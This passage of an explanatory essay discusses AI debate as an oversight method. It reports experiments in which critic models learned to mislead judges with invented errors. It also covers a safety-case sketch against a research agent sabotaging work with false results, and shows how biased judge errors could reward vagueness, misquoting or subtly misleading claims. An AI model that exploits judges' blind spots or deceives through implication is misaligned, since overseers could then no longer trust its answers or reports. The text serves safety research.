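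The solver's answers could improve even while the critic misled the judge. In one test, the researchers told both players to mislead a weakened judge. The solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, while the critic kept inventing errors. The model's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues discuss another training experiment, on easier mathematics problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Better answers after training are therefore not evidence that the judge attributed claims correctly.

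These results may not carry over to arguments about a bridge. Mathematics problems have clear answers, and Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. They also limited critiques to 150 words, because critics that could write at length came to win almost every debate. Under a word limit, critics leave more unsaid, so the judge has to infer more.

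### What a safety case requires of judges

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. They argue that the agent would be safe if training had made it good at debate, if being good at debate meant nearly always giving correct answers, if this remained true in use, and if the setting could tolerate the remaining errors.

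The link between good debating and correct answers depends on the judges, who are people or models imitating people. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. They require a limit on systematic errors, both in human judgement and in the models' imitation of it, but don't know how low the limit must be.

Attribution errors that consistently favour one side could invalidate this argument, depending on what they favour. If judges give the second speaker a small, fixed advantage whatever it says, neither debater can gain by behaving differently, so the errors don't reward dishonesty. If judges always read the case for "safe" more charitably, the model will learn to answer "safe" too often. Errors that favour a dishonest tactic, such as implying falsehoods or misquoting an opponent, will teach the model that tactic.

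Even a small bias in the judge's attribution errors could make training favour vagueness. Suppose an honest debater would win 55% of debates against a vague one if the judge made no attribution errors. If errors reverse 10% of verdicts at random, the honest debater still wins 54%. If the judge instead gives the vague debater the win in 10% of debates regardless of the arguments, the honest debater wins 49.5%, which is less than half. Debaters would also learn to create the conditions for these errors, so an error rate measured before training could be far too low.

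Buhl and colleagues discuss one such error. A judge who sees only one small part of an argument may miss an equivocation like the one in the iceberg debate. They note that cross-examination avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate, the protocol in their sketch, does not. They hope a future protocol can combine the two. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since tested prover-estimator debate with trained language models to study how its incentives can go wrong.

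The question under debate is another weakness. Under the sketch, models would debate questions such as whether the agent's research paper contains untrue claims before anyone uses the paper. Taken literally, that question holds the agent only to what it stated. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might pass this check. To catch them, the debate would also have to cover what the paper implies.
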